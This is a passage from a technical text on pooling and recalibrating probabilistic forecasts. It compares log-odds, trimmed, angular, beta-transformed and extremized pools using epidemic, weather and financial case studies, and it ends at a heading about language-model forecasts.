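Quantile averaging makes no sense for a yes/no event. Every quantile of such a forecast is 0 or 1, and averaging them can give 0.5, which is not a possible outcome. The log-odds pool instead converts each probability to log odds, averages, and converts back:

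ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.99 correspond to odds of 1.5 and 99. With equal weights, the pooled odds are √(1.5 × 99) = 12.2, which is a probability of 0.924. The linear pool gives 0.795. The two rules differ even more as the second forecast gets closer to 1:

| Forecasts | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| 0.6 and 0.99 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
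| 0.6 and 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.975 |
| 0.6 and 0.9999 | 0.800 | 0.992 |

With two equally weighted forecasts, the log-odds pool is always at least as far from 1/2 as the linear pool. This helps if extreme forecasts reflect strong evidence. For the calibrated experts who said 0.1 percent and 50 percent, the log-odds pool gives 3 percent and the linear pool 25 percent. But the log-odds pool also gives a careless 0.9999 great influence. A single forecast of exactly 0 or 1 determines the result, unless another forecast is at the opposite extreme, in which case the formula is undefined. Users therefore often need to set limits on the forecasts they accept, and their choice of limits can change the result considerably.

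One advantage of averaging log odds is that when news multiplies every forecaster's odds by the same factor, pooling before or after the update gives the same result. Suppose the news triples the odds for two forecasters. Each forecaster's log odds rise by ln 3, and so does the average, because the weights sum to one. If they start at 0.6 and 0.99 and have equal weights, the log-odds pool gives 0.973 in either order. The linear pool gives 0.921 if they pool first and 0.907 if they update first.

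If forecasters geometrically pool the probabilities of all the combined outcomes, they get the same result whether they update on the news before or after pooling, even if they disagree about how likely the news was. This is because conditioning removes the outcomes the news rules out and leaves the ratios among the rest unchanged. In the example of the horse Sugar, both orders give 0.71, whereas linear pooling gave 0.65 or 0.80, depending on the order.

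Averaging log odds does not make the pool calibrated. When the two rain experts say 1/3 and 2/3, the average log odds are zero and the pooled probability is 1/2, as in the linear pool. In the example with independent signals, the log-odds pool has a Brier score of 0.169, compared with 0.171 for the linear pool and 0.154 for the correct probabilities. Like the linear pool, the log-odds pool can't give a probability outside the range of the individual forecasts.

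For a quantity, the equivalent is the log-linear pool, whose density is proportional to the product of the components' densities, each raised to the power of its weight. Howerton and colleagues use two normal forecasts of case numbers, with means of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 10 and 5, to compare linear and quantile averages. Adding the log-linear pool gives:

| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation |
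|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 110 | 12.7 |
| Quantile average | 110 | 7.5 |
| Log-linear pool | 116 | 6.3 |

The log-linear pool moves toward the narrower, more confident forecast, which is a mistake if that forecast is overconfident. In *Locking and Quacking*, Yao and colleagues point out that the pool has a single peak when the components' log densities are concave, as they are for normal distributions.

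Fitting the weights of a logarithmic pool is harder than ordinary stacking because the constant that makes the density integrate to one changes with the weights. Yao and colleagues avoid computing it by using the Hyvärinen score, which depends only on the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome. In simulations with two candidate models, their method had one of the best average log scores whether both models were right, one was, or neither was. The method works only for continuous outcomes, and sampling from the result is harder than sampling from a linear pool.

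### Trimmed pools and medians

A trimmed pool averages only some of the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each value x. Exterior trimming drops the highest and lowest, so the forecasters it leaves out can change from one x to another. The median is the extreme case, since it keeps only the middle probability. Interior trimming drops the middle probabilities instead, which widens the pooled distribution and suits overconfident forecasters whose forecasts cluster together.

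Consider five normal forecasts with variance 1, centred on 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 6. The last one may be a typing error.

| Rule | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.8 | 5.66 |
| Quantile average | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| Linear pool without the highest and lowest | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Quantile averaging keeps the outlier from widening the forecast but still lets it shift the centre. The median prevents both.

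Taking the median of the probabilities usually gives the same result as taking the median of the quantiles. With an odd number of continuous, strictly increasing distribution functions, the median probability at x is at most u exactly when most of the functions have a u-quantile of at least x, which means that the median u-quantile is at least x. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows this equivalence under certain conditions. It also finds that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when experts are independent and well calibrated.

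Howerton and colleagues tested exterior trimming by adding a fifth epidemic model with an unusually high transmission rate. For peak cases, the trimmed linear pool scored better than the untrimmed one for 69 percent of outcomes, but a quantile average, trimmed or not, scored best of the four methods for 59 percent. For total cases, one of the two linear pools scored best for 70 percent of outcomes.

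Trimming can also discard a forecaster who knows something the others don't. For point forecasts, which raise the same issue, Wang and colleagues report little consensus on whether the mean or the median does better.

### Angular combining

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, propose averaging the components' distribution functions along parallel lines that slope down to the right across their plot. Each line crosses every function once. With two equally weighted components, the midpoint of the crossings is a point on the combined function. Horizontal lines give the quantile average, and vertical lines give the linear pool. Taylor and Meng prove that the mean of the combined distribution is the average of the components' means at any angle.

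For the two normal forecasts centred on 0 and 2, lines that fall by 0.1 in probability per unit give a 90 percent interval from −0.89 to 2.89. This is wider than the quantile average's interval and narrower than the linear pool's. With enough past outcomes, forecasters can choose the lines' angle that would have scored best on them, instead of deciding in advance how much of the disagreement to keep.

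A single angle may not suit the whole distribution. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng therefore let the angle change gradually across the distribution, a method they call radial averaging. Depending on the settings, the combined forecast can be narrower than the quantile average or wider than the linear pool.

### Comparisons in epidemic forecasting

Epidemic forecasting hubs have compared these rules on a large scale. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams for one to four weeks ahead. Each death forecast had 23 quantiles. The usual score for this format is the weighted interval score (WIS), which is twice the average quantile loss over the submitted levels and so approximates the CRPS.

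Quantile averaging is convenient when forecasts are submitted as quantiles. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (2025) chose it partly because linear pools are difficult to compute from quantiles alone. To compute one, analysts first have to fill in each forecast's distribution between the submitted quantiles and guess the shape of its tails.

The Hub originally averaged quantiles but switched to their median in July 2020. Ray and colleagues explain that teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or anomalies in the data. Some teams also went from among the best to among the worst within weeks, which made weights based on past scores unreliable. Ray and colleagues concluded that an equally weighted median was a good choice under these conditions, and that weighting teams could help when some had a stable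 record of good forecasts.

Yu and colleagues compared four rules on the Hub's forecasts of weekly deaths, weighting all teams equally. The data covered the whole country, the 50 states and Washington, D.C., from June 2020 to January 2022. They used the first half to choose the initial angles and tested the rules on the second half, updating the angles as new outcomes arrived.

| Rule | Average score, national forecasts | Improvement over linear pool, all 52 locations | Average width of 95% interval (deaths) |
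|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 780 | – | 706 |
| Quantile average | 682 | −4.5% | 377 |
| Angular | 707 | 2.2% | 492 |
| Radial | 693 | 4.0% | 369 |

Quantile averaging was best for the national forecasts but worse than the linear pool for the typical location, so their ranking depends on how one averages the scores. The plain average over all 52 locations favours quantile averaging, 43.7 to 44.1, because the national forecasts have by far the largest errors. The linear pool was the worst calibrated of the four rules at most probability levels, but its middle quantiles were the most accurate. Quantile averaging did better in the upper tail.

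Flu forecasts gave a different result. In *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts of weekly flu hospitalizations from the 2021–22 and 2022–23 FluSight competitions. The forecasts came from 42 models by 25 teams and covered 54 locations, one to four weeks ahead. They gave every available model equal weight.

| Forecast | WIS | Absolute error of the median | Outcomes in 50% interval | Outcomes in 95% interval |
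|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.7 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |
| Quantile average | 39.5 | 54.6 | 46% | 78% |
| Simple baseline | 47.1 | 57.2 | 50% | 78% |

The linear pool's advantage came mainly from its wide intervals. Ten of the individual models forecast for at least 80 percent of the two seasons, and their 95 percent intervals contained only 45 to 92 percent of outcomes. Linear pooling made up for this overconfidence in the tails but left the 50 percent intervals slightly too wide. The choice of normal or lognormal tails when reconstructing the distributions made almost no difference.

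The second season had an unusually early and large peak, when wide intervals were especially useful. Shandross and colleagues found that the median and the quantile average did better in calmer periods, and warned that the linear pool's intervals may be too wide in other short-term settings. Two seasons are too few to settle which method to use for flu, even with data from many locations.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub made longer-term projections under assumptions about factors such as vaccination. From its fourth round, it used a linear pool that excluded the highest and lowest values. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* explains that the organizers had come to see the models as different hypotheses rather than noisy versions of the same forecast. Shandross and colleagues report that this trimmed pool performed best because the models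 tended to be more overconfident in longer-term projections.

### Matching the rule to the situation

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the conditions under which common rules give the correct probability for a yes/no question. The correct way to combine 0.3 and 0.8 depends on where the numbers came from:

- If each number applies in a different case, and the two cases are equally likely, the linear pool's 0.55 is correct.
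- If the forecasters have a shared prior of 1/2 and independent evidence, their log odds should add, which gives 0.63.
- If the forecasters have such evidence but each reports log odds twice as large as it justifies, the log-odds pool's 0.57 is correct.
- If the numbers are probabilities of two independent events, and the question is whether at least one will happen, the answer is 0.86.

All four answers are above 1/2, so a test that counts only correct yes/no predictions can't distinguish between them. Tammet and colleagues therefore also compare the rules by logarithmic score and by the loss from decisions made at other thresholds.

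Their experiments assume a yes/no question, two sources, and a fully known process that generates the reports and outcomes. This setup lets them check that each rule works in the situation it was derived for and measure how much worse the wrong one performs. Users of real forecasts rarely know the process, so they may need past outcomes to find out which rule fits.

| Rule | Spread | Calibration | Suitable use |
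|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Increases with disagreement | Underconfident if components are calibrated; can offset overconfidence | Components represent rival possibilities, or are overconfident |
| Quantile average | Lower variance than the linear pool | Still underconfident if components are calibrated | One quantity, with centres that differ mainly by noise |
| Median | Usually narrower than the linear pool | Better than the linear pool for independent, calibrated experts | Outliers are likely and past scores are unreliable |
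| Linear pool with exterior trimming | Usually narrower than the full pool | Can reduce underconfidence, or worsen overconfidence | Real disagreement mixed with occasional outliers |
| Angular combining | Between the quantile average and the linear pool | Depends on the angle | Enough past outcomes to choose the angle |
| Log-odds pool | For two equal weights, at least as far from 1/2 as the linear pool | Not calibrated in general | Yes/no events where extreme forecasts reflect strong evidence |

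## Recalibrating the pool

A user who finds that a pool is miscalibrated can keep the pool and correct its probabilities. The work has three steps:

1. Pool the components' forecasts for outcomes that played no part in fitting the components.
2. Use those outcomes to fit a function that turns pooled probabilities into corrected ones.
3. Score the corrected forecasts and the original pool on fresh outcomes.

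Skipping the third step makes almost any correction look good. If the family of functions includes "no change", the best-scoring function can't score worse than the uncorrected pool on the data used to choose it.

In the rain example, mapping the pool's 1/2 to 2/3 and its 1/3 to 0 restores calibration and lowers the Brier score from 0.204 to 0.148, the lowest score achievable with the two experts' forecasts. The correction takes little data to estimate. After 60 days with a pooled probability of 1/2, the estimated rain frequency has a standard error of 6 percentage points, and this estimation error adds about 0.002 to the average Brier score.

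A linear regression of the outcome on the two forecasts gives the coherent formula from earlier, 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 4/3, which no non-negative weights that sum to one could match. But without those constraints on the weights, the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If both experts ever said 2/3, the regression would give a probability of 4/3.

Correcting the average can't recover information lost in averaging. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same equal-weight average as forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose it rains on 50 percent of days with the first pair and 30 percent of days with the second, and the pairs are equally common. Any function of the average gives the same forecast on all these days, and the best such forecast is 0.4. Its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than that of the best forecast based on which pair occurred. Unequal weights would separate these two pairs but give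 some other pairs the same average.

### Correcting a distribution

For a numerical quantity, the correction adjusts cumulative probabilities. If the pool's distribution function is F, the corrected one is τ(F(y)), where τ rises from 0 to 1. The ideal τ is the distribution function of the pool's PIT values, F(Y). Applying it makes the corrected forecast's PIT uniform, because a continuous variable passed through its own distribution function is uniform.

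Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, show how much such a correction can improve the logarithmic score. The corrected density is the pool's density times the slope of τ at the PIT, F(y), so the improvement is the logarithm of that slope. The expected improvement can't exceed the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from uniformity, which is the average logarithm of the PIT's density. If a pool's PIT histogram is nearly flat, recalibration can therefore hardly improve its expected score, and a badly estimated τ can make it worse.

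Using the same τ for every pooled forecast corrects only the average error in width. If the pool is too narrow when its components agree and too wide when they disagree, both errors can remain.

### The beta-transformed pool

The beta-transformed linear pool uses the distribution function of a beta distribution, B, as τ:

G(y) = B(Σ wᵢFᵢ(y); α, β).

The beta distribution lives on the interval from 0 to 1, and its density is proportional to x^(α−1)(1 − x)^(β−1). When α and β are both 1, B(x) = x and the result is the linear pool. Other values change the pool's cumulative probabilities as follows:

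| α, β | 0.1 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.9 becomes | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 | Narrower |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Wider |
| 2, 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | Shifts to higher values |
| 1, 2 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.99 | Shifts to lower values |

Ranjan and Gneiting introduced the method in 2010 for yes/no events, where B acts directly on the pooled probability. With α = β = 2, for example, a pooled probability of 0.7 becomes 0.78. They illustrated the method by combining statistical forecasts of the chance of precipitation with those of the US National Weather Service.

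Gneiting and Ranjan fit the weights, α and β together, by maximizing the sum over past outcomes of

ln(Σ wᵢfᵢ(y)) + ln b(Σ wᵢFᵢ(y); α, β),

where b is the beta density. The first term is what stacking maximizes. The second depends on the weights too, so the best weights for a corrected pool generally differ from the stacking weights. A component that would make a plain pool too wide can earn more weight once α and β can narrow the result.

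They prove that the beta transform can produce any PIT variance between 0 and 1/4, even when the weights are fixed in advance and equal, if the distributions are continuous and the components together cover the same range as the outcome. When α and β are close to zero, B is nearly flat at 1/2 over most of its range, so the PIT is almost always near 1/2 and its variance is near zero. When α and β are very large, B is nearly a step. Placing the step at the outcome's median sends half the PIT values to 0 and half to 1, which gives a variance of 1/4. The variance changes continuously between these extremes, so some choice of α and β gives 1/12. If all the components are too wide, no choice of weights gives a linear pool that variance.

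This proves only neutral dispersion. A PIT histogram with two peaks can have a variance of exactly 1/12, and the two beta parameters may not be enough to flatten it. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, write that the result ensures the beta pool is calibrated when its components are, which is more than the theorem proves.

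### Adjusting the spread

The spread-adjusted linear pool has a single extra parameter, c. It shrinks or stretches every component around its own median before averaging:

G(y) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(μᵢ + (y − μᵢ)/c),

where μᵢ is component i's median. Values of c below 1 narrow the components. Meteorologists had been using a version of this as an ad hoc fix for overly wide pools, with estimates of c between 0.65 and 1.03 in one study that Gneiting and Ranjan cite.

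In the earlier Gaussian example, the pool of five calibrated forecasters had an average variance of 1.9, including 0.4 from disagreement, but its mean had a squared error of only 1.1. Matching the variance to the squared error requires 1.5c² + 0.4 = 1.1, so c is 0.68. The shrunken components then have a variance of 0.7, the same overconfident value that gave a well-matched pool before. The adjustment makes each component overconfident to compensate for pooling.

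The parameter c leaves the distances between the medians unchanged, so adjusting it can't make the pool narrower than the disagreement alone makes it. Gneiting and Ranjan show that this can make neutral dispersion impossible, as can a large bias in the same direction in all the components. But c is easy to interpret, and they suggest that it may suit expert opinions better than a beta transform, particularly if each expert's distribution is symmetric with one peak.

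### Temperatures and stock returns

Gneiting and Ranjan compared the three pools in one simulation and on two real data sets. They fitted each pool by optimizing its logarithmic score on a training set and tested it on later or independent outcomes.

The simulated outcome was the sum of a shared signal, three private signals and noise. Each of three calibrated forecasters saw the shared signal and one private signal. The simulation had 500 training and 500 test outcomes.

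The second data set was two-day-ahead forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. The eight components came from runs of a regional weather model that started from different weather centres' data. Each run gave a single temperature, which Gneiting and Ranjan turned into a normal distribution by correcting its bias and estimating its error. They trained on 500 days from January 2006 to August 2007 and tested on the next 559.

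The third was a forecast of the next day's return on the S&P 500 stock index. One component modelled changes in volatility and the other modelled how one day's return affects the next. The training set covered 4,133 days up to the end of 1978, and the test set 4,298 days up to the end of 1995.

| Forecast | Simulation: PIT variance | Log score | Seattle: PIT variance | Log score | S&P 500: PIT variance | Log score |
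|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best component | 0.085 | 1.992 | 0.069 | 2.041 | 0.081 | −3.458 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.922 | 0.057 | 2.010 | 0.079 | −3.469 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.892 | 0.070 | 1.961 | 0.083 | −3.470 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.886 | 0.072 | 1.960 | 0.084 | −3.470 |

Lower log scores are better, and a PIT variance of 0.083 indicates neutral dispersion. In Seattle, correcting the pool improved the log score more than switching from the best component to the pool had. The fitted c was 0.77, and both beta parameters were 1.47. The linear pool gave three of the eight components a weight of 0.005 or less, whereas the beta pool dropped only one. The dropped component came from the same institution as the most heavily weighted one and added little to it.

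Correcting the linear pool made little difference for the S&P 500, where the pool was only slightly too wide. A single model that included both volatility and the effect of the previous day's return scored −3.473, better than any pool of the separate forecasts. In this case, the information behind the separate forecasts was available, so it could be combined directly in one model.

In the simulation, combining the forecasters' means correctly would give an expected log score of about 1.78, compared with 1.886 for the beta pool. The correct weights on the three means sum to 1.52, because averaging reduces each private signal to only about a third of its proper strength. Both corrections narrow the forecast, but neither moves its centre far enough.

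### Logistic and isotonic corrections

For yes/no events, a common correction is logistic regression on the pool's log odds:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the pooled probability and q the corrected one. A slope b above 1 pushes probabilities away from 1/2, and the intercept a moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling, in the two-class case, is this formula with a = 0 and b = 1/T.

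This works well in the earlier example of two experts with independent signals. With a slope of 2 and no intercept, the pool's Brier score falls from 0.171 to 0.154, which equals the score of the correct probabilities to three decimals. This is possible because each of the four pairs of forecasts has a different average, and the averages rise in the same order as the correct probabilities.

In the rain example, it never rains when the pooled probability is 1/3, so the likelihood keeps increasing as the slope grows, and the estimate never converges. A penalty on large slopes makes the estimate converge, but it leaves the corrected probability slightly above zero.

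Isotonic correction replaces the formula with pool-adjacent-violators, the algorithm behind the earlier reliability diagrams. The algorithm estimates a frequency for each pooled probability, and that frequency becomes the corrected probability. This method can follow any rising curve when there are plenty of outcomes, but with few it is prone to producing probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. For example, if the lowest group contains ten days and all were dry, its corrected probability of rain is zero, though a 20 percent daily chance of rain would produce ten dry days in a row about one time in nine. The next wet day in that group then receives an infinite logarithmic score.

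Wu and Griffin describe a version of recalibration for forecasts of quantities, developed by Kuleshov and colleagues (2018). It fits an isotonic curve to the forecasts' cumulative probabilities and gives intervals with the right coverage when the calibration set is large enough and conditions stay the same.

Logistic stacking goes back to the individual forecasts and gives each its own coefficient:

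ln(q/(1 − q)) = b₀ + Σ bᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

The log-odds pool is the special case with no intercept and non-negative coefficients that sum to one. If n calibrated forecasters share a prior probability π and have independent evidence, the correct coefficients are all 1, and the intercept is −(n − 1) ln(π/(1 − π)), which removes the extra copies of the prior. With unequal coefficients, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 can produce a different pooled forecast from two forecasts of 0.5.

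This much flexibility is risky on small data sets. Vassend fitted a logistic regression on six forecasts to 65 observations, and it did worse than always forecasting 0.5. Fitting one slope to the pool is much safer than fitting six coefficients.

### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a combined probability away from 1/2, usually with the formula

q = pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

This multiplies the log odds by a, so it is the logistic correction without an intercept. People often use it with a fixed value of a when they have no record to estimate it from.

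Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving the average away from 0.5 should help. Their first reason is random error. Probabilities can't go past 0 or 1, so errors near the ends of the scale pull the average toward the middle. Suppose the evidence supports 0.9, but half the forecasters are 1.5 too high in log odds and the other half are 1.5 too low. The two groups forecast 0.976 and 0.668, which average 0.82. Averaging their log odds would give 0.9 and need no correction.

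The second reason is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows, like the two climate experts who both say 0.9 based on separate evidence. This affects the median and the log-odds average as well as the mean. For the climate experts, the right value of a is 2, which gives 0.988. Baron and colleagues conclude that the same formula can correct for both problems, with different values of a for the mean and the median.

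Gneiting and Ranjan give a case where an extremizing formula is exactly right. Two experts each see one of two independent standard normal signals, x₁ and x₂, and an event has probability Φ(x₁ + x₂), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The correct combination converts each forecast to a normal quantile, multiplies it by √2, adds the two results and converts the sum back to a probability. When both experts forecast 0.7, the combined forecast is 0.93.

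Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested the idea on 69 geopolitical questions that more than 1,300 people had forecast. Their method averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a factor *a*. Their estimates of *a* ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. The method did better than several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

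That range is wide enough that borrowing different values from it can give very different results. With a = 1.16, a combined probability of 0.8 becomes 0.83, and with a = 3.92 it becomes 0.996. If 0.8 was already correct, even a = 2 raises it to 0.94 and worsens the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18.

Extremizing makes the pooled forecast worse when the forecasters are overconfident enough to offset the underconfidence that pooling introduces, or when they share most of their evidence. In the earlier example, the average was already too extreme because a shared success was counted twice.

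The formula also moves probabilities away from 1/2, which is the wrong reference point in the rain example because no value of a can change the pool's 1/2 into the correct 2/3. The base rate of rain is 4/9, and multiplying the pool's distance from 4/9 by four gives exactly 2/3 and 0. This problem matters more for rare events. If an event usually happens 1 percent of the time, a pooled probability of 0.1 is evidence that it is likelier than usual, but extremizing around 1/2 would lower that probability.

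### Influenza with 27 models

A single beta transform can't flatten a PIT histogram with several peaks. Bassetti and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed averaging several transforms. With K of them, the beta mixture is

G(y) = Σₖ θₖB(Σᵢ wₖᵢFᵢ(y); αₖ, βₖ),

where the θₖ are non-negative and sum to one. Each transform has its own set of component weights, so the number of parameters rises quickly.

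In *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (2022), Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues tried this on 27 models from the FluSight competition. The models predicted the percentage of US doctors' visits that were for flu-like illness, one to four weeks ahead, nationally and in ten regions. For each test season from 2016–17 to 2018–19, the researchers fitted the pools to all earlier seasons back to 2010–11. They chose the number of transforms by leaving out one season at a time, and two were enough.

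| Pool | Free parameters | Average log score, test seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 26 | 3.06 |
| Beta-transformed | 28 | 3.03 |
| Mixture of two beta transforms | 57 | 3.02 |

The equal-weight linear pool was the worst of the six methods compared. The penalty for any one forecast was capped at 10, so the score is, strictly speaking, not proper. The beta transform's two extra parameters accounted for most of the improvement over the linear pool, and the mixture's other 29 parameters improved the score by a further 0.01.

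Calibration was less satisfactory. The linear pools were too wide, as theory predicts when the component models are well calibrated. The beta transforms removed the excess width, but in the test seasons the corrected forecasts were consistently too low, more so at longer horizons. They had been better calibrated in the training seasons, so Wattanachit and colleagues suspect overfitting. The 2017–18 test season was also among the most severe in years. The researchers accept that some health officials may prefer a wide forecast because it is more likely to include such a season.

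### How much data a correction needs

By the same large-sample approximation as for stacking weights, fitting d parameters to n independent outcomes worsens the expected log score by about d/(2n). A correction pays only if it gains more than this. For a normal forecast centred in the right place but too wide, the break-even points are roughly:

| Standard deviation too large by | Largest possible gain | Outcomes needed, 2 parameters | Outcomes needed, 13 parameters |
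|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.043 | 23 | 150 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 120 | 760 |
| 5% | 0.002 | 430 | 2,800 |

These figures assume that the correction can take the right shape and that the outcomes are independent. When forecasts cover neighbouring regions or consecutive weeks, there are fewer independent outcomes than forecasts.

Cunen and colleagues compared small and large training samples by simulating forecasts of when an event would happen, from two sources that each had information the other lacked. With 1,000 training years, the beta pool was well calibrated and the linear pool's forecasts were too wide. With 20 training years, the beta pool's forecasts were too narrow, and when one source was much better than the other, every combination did worse than the better source alone.

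They also tested a Gaussian pool, which averages the components' cumulative probabilities on the scale of normal quantiles, then shifts and rescales the result. It too was overconfident when trained on 20 years of data. Replacing the final normal distribution with a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when the sample is small, greatly improved its calibration. The same change should help wherever someone estimates a forecast's width from a short record.

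Their real data concerned the first day of the autumn with an average temperature below freezing, at 103 locations in Norway and neighbouring areas. One source was a seasonal forecast issued on September 1, and the other a shorter-range forecast issued on September 30. For each location and year from 1999 to 2018, they fitted the combination to the other 19 years. They did this twice, once with raw temperature forecasts and once after adjusting each source's mean and spread to match past observations. The scores are a version of the CRPS:

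| Forecast | Adjusted sources | Raw sources |
|---|---|---|
| Historical dates only | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Seasonal forecast | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Shorter-range forecast | 0.0854 | 0.1239 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| Linear pool, fitted weight | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |
| Gaussian pool | 0.0762 | 0.0772 |

With raw sources, the beta pool was the only method to beat the historical dates, because it could correct large errors that the linear pool could not. The linear pool did best with adjusted sources and looked well calibrated, since little error remained to correct and the beta pool's two extra parameters mostly fitted noise.

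Baran and Lerch's *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2017) compares linear, spread-adjusted and beta-transformed pools with a much more flexible Bayesian method. Its four case studies cover wind speed and precipitation in the western United States and Hungary. Wattanachit and colleagues report that methods of intermediate flexibility did best. Gneiting and Ranjan themselves say that the plain linear pool may be the best choice when training data are scarce.

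### When the error changes

A correction fitted to the whole record fixes the average error over that record. If a pool was too wide for ten years and has been too narrow since, the two errors may cancel in the average, so that the fitted correction changes nothing.

Wu and Griffin tried corrections that change over time. After each outcome, their method moves the correction's parameters a small step in the direction that would have most improved the latest score. The right step size isn't known in advance, so they run five versions in parallel, from one whose parameters never change to one whose parameters change quickly, and weight them by recent performance. A second method adds a small neural network that sets part of the correction from the shape of the current forecast, before the outcome is known. For example, a pool often becomes wider when its weights shift, and the network can adjust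 the correction immediately.

In simulations of 2,001 periods, they compared these with fixed corrections refitted every 50 periods to all past data. The table shows improvements in log score over the uncorrected pool. The spline is a flexible curve with 16 parameters.

| Pool's error | Fixed beta | Step-by-step beta | Beta with network | Fixed spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow, constant | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
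| Biased, constant | 0.104 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.096 |
| Two peaks in the PIT | 0.001 | −0.010 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Too wide, by varying amounts | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.129 | 0.061 |
| Switches between too wide and too narrow | 0.025 | 0.116 | 0.143 | 0.040 |

When the error was constant, a fixed correction did best because it used all the past data, while the others kept reacting to noise. The step-by-step correction did better than the fixed one only in the last row, where the two errors largely cancelled over the whole record, and not under slow drift. Its parameters changed only after a change in the error had shown up in the outcomes, and by then the error had often changed again. Updating can also make successive PIT values depend on each other, even as it flattens their histogram.

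On real data, they pooled 32 models to forecast monthly changes in nine exchange rates. The pool was already close to calibrated for most currencies, and no correction significantly improved its log score for any currency. Some corrections made it significantly worse. For example, the fixed spline worsened the score by about 0.04 a month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar.

The pool for quarterly US inflation clearly tended to predict too much inflation. A fixed beta correction improved the log score by 0.032 and a step-by-step one by 0.026, but neither gain was significant. The fixed spline, which had 13 parameters here and at most 150 past outcomes to fit them, worsened the score by 0.045. The 95 percent intervals benefited more from the step-by-step beta correction, which improved their score by about 9 percent, a significant gain. On a shorter test period of 100 quarters,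 the fixed beta correction worsened the pool's log score by 0.068, so even the simplest correction can go out of date.

For a pool whose error seems stable, a beta or logistic correction refitted on all past data is the sensible first choice. Using a correction that changes over time requires evidence that the error has changed a lot and that the change lasts long enough to track. Wu and Griffin also cite van der Meer and colleagues (2024), who found such a case in wind power, where updating a beta pool after each outcome beat the best fixed combination, even one chosen in hindsight.

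### Calibeating

All these methods rely on the future resembling some part of the past. Foster and Hart (2023), in *"Calibeating": Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game*, give a guarantee that doesn't need this assumption. Under their basic rule for yes/no events, if the pool's forecast is 0.4, the new forecast is the frequency of the event on all earlier occasions when the pool's forecast was 0.4.

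Over time, this rule's Brier score is at most negligibly higher than the pool's score minus its reliability penalty. If the event's frequency over the first i − 1 uses of a pooled value is m, the rule forecasts m on the next use and incurs a penalty of (y − m)², where y is the outcome. Including that outcome raises the total penalty of the best single replacement for the pooled value, chosen in hindsight, by (1 − 1/i)(y − m)². The rule's total penalty therefore grows by at most 1/i more than the hindsight choice's on the i-th use. Over n uses, the difference is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than 1 + ln n.

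Over 300 days of the rain example, the pool forecasts 1/2 on 200 days and 1/3 on 100. The rule's total excess loss over the best recalibration is at most 6.3 + 5.6 = 11.9, or 0.040 a day. That recalibration lowers the pool's loss by 0.056 a day, so the rule is certain to beat the pool, whatever order the wet and dry days come in. If a pool's forecasts take many different values, they need to be rounded first, and the bound takes longer to become useful. With 20 values used equally often, the bound is 0.098 a day after 1,000 days and 0.014 after 10,000.

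The rule's own forecasts may still be miscalibrated for some sequences of outcomes. No deterministic rule can avoid this, because it could rain on exactly the days when the forecast is below 1/2. Foster and Hart show that a rule that adds some randomness to its forecasts can be calibrated and still achieve the better Brier score.

The guarantee compares the recalibrated forecasts with the best fixed replacement for each pooled value. If events with a pooled forecast of 0.4 happen 20% of the time one year and 60% the next, with equally many forecasts each year, the best fixed replacement is still 0.4, so the guarantee does not imply any improvement for that value.

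Foster and Hart extend the method to several forecasters at once. One way is to group days by the full set of forecasts instead of their average. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 then fall in a different group from forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, so the rule can recover information that averaging loses. But five forecasters who each use ten probabilities can produce 100,000 groups, most of which would never contain enough days to be useful.

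## A worked case: pooling forecasts from language models

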